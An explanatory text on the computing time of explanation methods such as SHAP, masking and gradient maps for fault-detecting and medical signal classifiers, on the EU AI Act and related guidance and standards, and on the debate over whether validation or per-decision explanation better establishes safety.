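Chen and colleagues timed SHEP, their fast approximation of SHAP, on signals of 2,000 samples, each lasting 0.2 seconds. They compared it with a sampled version of SHAP and with masking, a form of occlusion. The table gives the seconds needed to explain one signal. The last column uses larger patches, which make the explanation coarser.

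| Explanation shown as | Masking | SHEP | SHAP | SHEP, largest patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope spectrum | 0.09 | 2.4 | 23 | 0.23 |
| Frequency spectrum | 0.30 | 12 | 61 | 0.38 |
| Carrier and modulation map | 4.4 | 130 | 657 | 3.4 |
| Time-frequency image | 5.0 | 162 | 784 | 3.6 |

Masking is fast, but it assigns relevance only to components that are present. It misses cases where the absence of a component supports the label, such as when a signal is labeled healthy because it has no fault peaks.

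Gradient methods are faster still. In *Fusion-CAM* (2026), a Grad-CAM map of an image took 0.023 seconds on average, while a map from Score-CAM, which runs the network many times, took 3.4 seconds. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025) reports that maps for 87 microscope slides of prostate tissue took 3.3 days with occlusion and two hours with HiResCAM.

How quickly an explanation must be computed depends on the setting. Light aircraft typically spend 30 to 60 minutes on the ground between flights, which is enough time for integrated gradients. With 50 steps, the method needs 51 forward and backward passes through the network. LiteInception's diagnosis network takes 6.35 milliseconds for a forward pass on an ordinary processor, so an explanation should take around a second, or about two minutes on a device a hundred times slower. A circuit breaker that rarely opens leaves plenty of time for SHAP. A nurse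 has to respond to an infant's slow heartbeat at once, so only masking or a gradient method is fast enough, and even then the nurse may have no time to study the result.

Reading the explanations can take longer than computing them. Explaining the 1,098 alarms in the earlier example would take about ten days of computing with SHAP on time-frequency images, or an hour and a half with masking. If an engineer spent five minutes on each alarm, reading the explanations would take about 92 hours, 83 of them on false alarms.

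### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for high-risk systems. A monitoring classifier can count as high-risk if it is a safety component in the electricity supply or part of a medical device, but one that only helps schedule maintenance may not.

The European Commission's *Article 13* contains the current text of the transparency duty. Providers, the companies that develop a system, must design it so that the organisations using it can interpret its output. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, how the provider measured this, and which known circumstances could affect its accuracy. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

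The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. The article mentions interpretation tools as an example of what can help, but it does not name any method. A provider could offer a heat map as such a tool but would still have to report accuracy, and neither article treats a heat map as evidence that a system is accurate or safe.

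These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the law firm Freshfields, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that providers need to demonstrate compliance would not be ready in time.

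Under the amendment, the AI Act's high-risk requirements will also no longer apply directly to industrial machines, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. The Commission must instead add these requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation, and the additions should apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, expects that manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. For machines with self-learning control systems, it requires a log of the software's safety-related decisions, not an explanation of them.

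Aircraft also have their own legislation. The Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules under the EU's civil aviation regulation.

### Advice and safety standards

Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint principles for transparency in machine-learning medical devices in 2024. They recommend telling users about a device's purpose, performance and limitations, and about its logic when that information is available. The principles are advice, and a manufacturer can follow them without providing a heat map.

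The EU's aviation safety agency published guidance on machine learning in the same year. It separates the explanations that developers and accident investigators need from those that a crew needs during operation. The crew must get an explanation in time to use it, so a method that takes 13 minutes would be too slow for a decision in flight. The guidance prepares for future rules but does not itself bind manufacturers.

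Functional-safety standards cover equipment that must work when a hazard arises, such as an automatic shutdown system. They are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. The general standard, IEC 61508, limits the probability that a safety function fails when needed. For functions that operate rarely, even the lowest level requires the function to fail less than once in every ten times it is needed. An automatic shutdown that depended entirely on a classifier that missed one fault in six, as LiteInception does, would not meet this level, however good the classifier's explanations were. A 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC discusses explainability as one property of AI in safety functions, but technical reports do not set requirements.

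None of this advice treats a heat map as sufficient evidence of safety.

### Validation or explanation

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that doctors should not rely on explanations of individual AI decisions. A heat map shows where the network found evidence but not what that evidence was, so doctors tend to assume that the network saw what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough validation instead, both in the hospital where a system was developed and elsewhere. Medicine already accepts drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials show that they work.

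The EAGLE trial is an example of such validation. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* describes a trial that randomly assigned groups of primary-care clinicians to receive results from a network that detects a weakly pumping heart. Receiving these results led to more new diagnoses within 90 days. Patients with a positive result had more heart ultrasounds, which let doctors check the network's answer directly, but the total number of ultrasounds did not rise substantially. The trial did not establish whether patients lived longer or felt better.

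Defenders of explanation say that patients and doctors need reasons to contest a decision. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should be able to challenge an AI diagnosis, and that to do so they need to know how the system uses data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the system and the doctor. A heat map provides little of this information, and some of it can come only from validation. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not extend to critical infrastructure.

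Explanations can also help find flaws in a model, a use that Ghassemi and her co-authors accept. Wei and colleagues used importance scores this way before they trained LiteInception. Fuel quantity was strongly associated with some faults but had little influence on the network. They concluded that the association came from flight length and removed the fuel sensors. They also removed outside temperature, which probably reflected the season. Using both the scores and their knowledge of engines, they dropped eight of the 23 channels, and accuracy in naming faults rose from 69.69% to 77.58%.

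The disagreement therefore mainly concerns explanations of single decisions, and the evidence for these is weak. In the trial with a deliberately biased classifier, heat maps did little to restore the clinicians' accuracy. Jia and colleagues add that small changes in an ECG can alter a heat map considerably. But the validation that Ghassemi and her co-authors recommend is also rare. Jia and colleagues report that researchers have tested fewer than 15% of published AI models for children's heart rhythms on independent data from several centres.

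Validation is also difficult when faults are rare. If a classifier catches all of 300 independent faults, an engineer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. If one recording in 1,000 contains a fault, collecting 300 faults takes about 300,000 recordings, and the test is meaningful only if the faults come from bearings that were not in the training data. Engineers can stage faults to save time, but these may differ from real ones. Explanations of only a few recordings can reveal that a classifier relies on a power-supply hum, but they cannot replace the 300 faults because they do not measure how often the classifier misses one.
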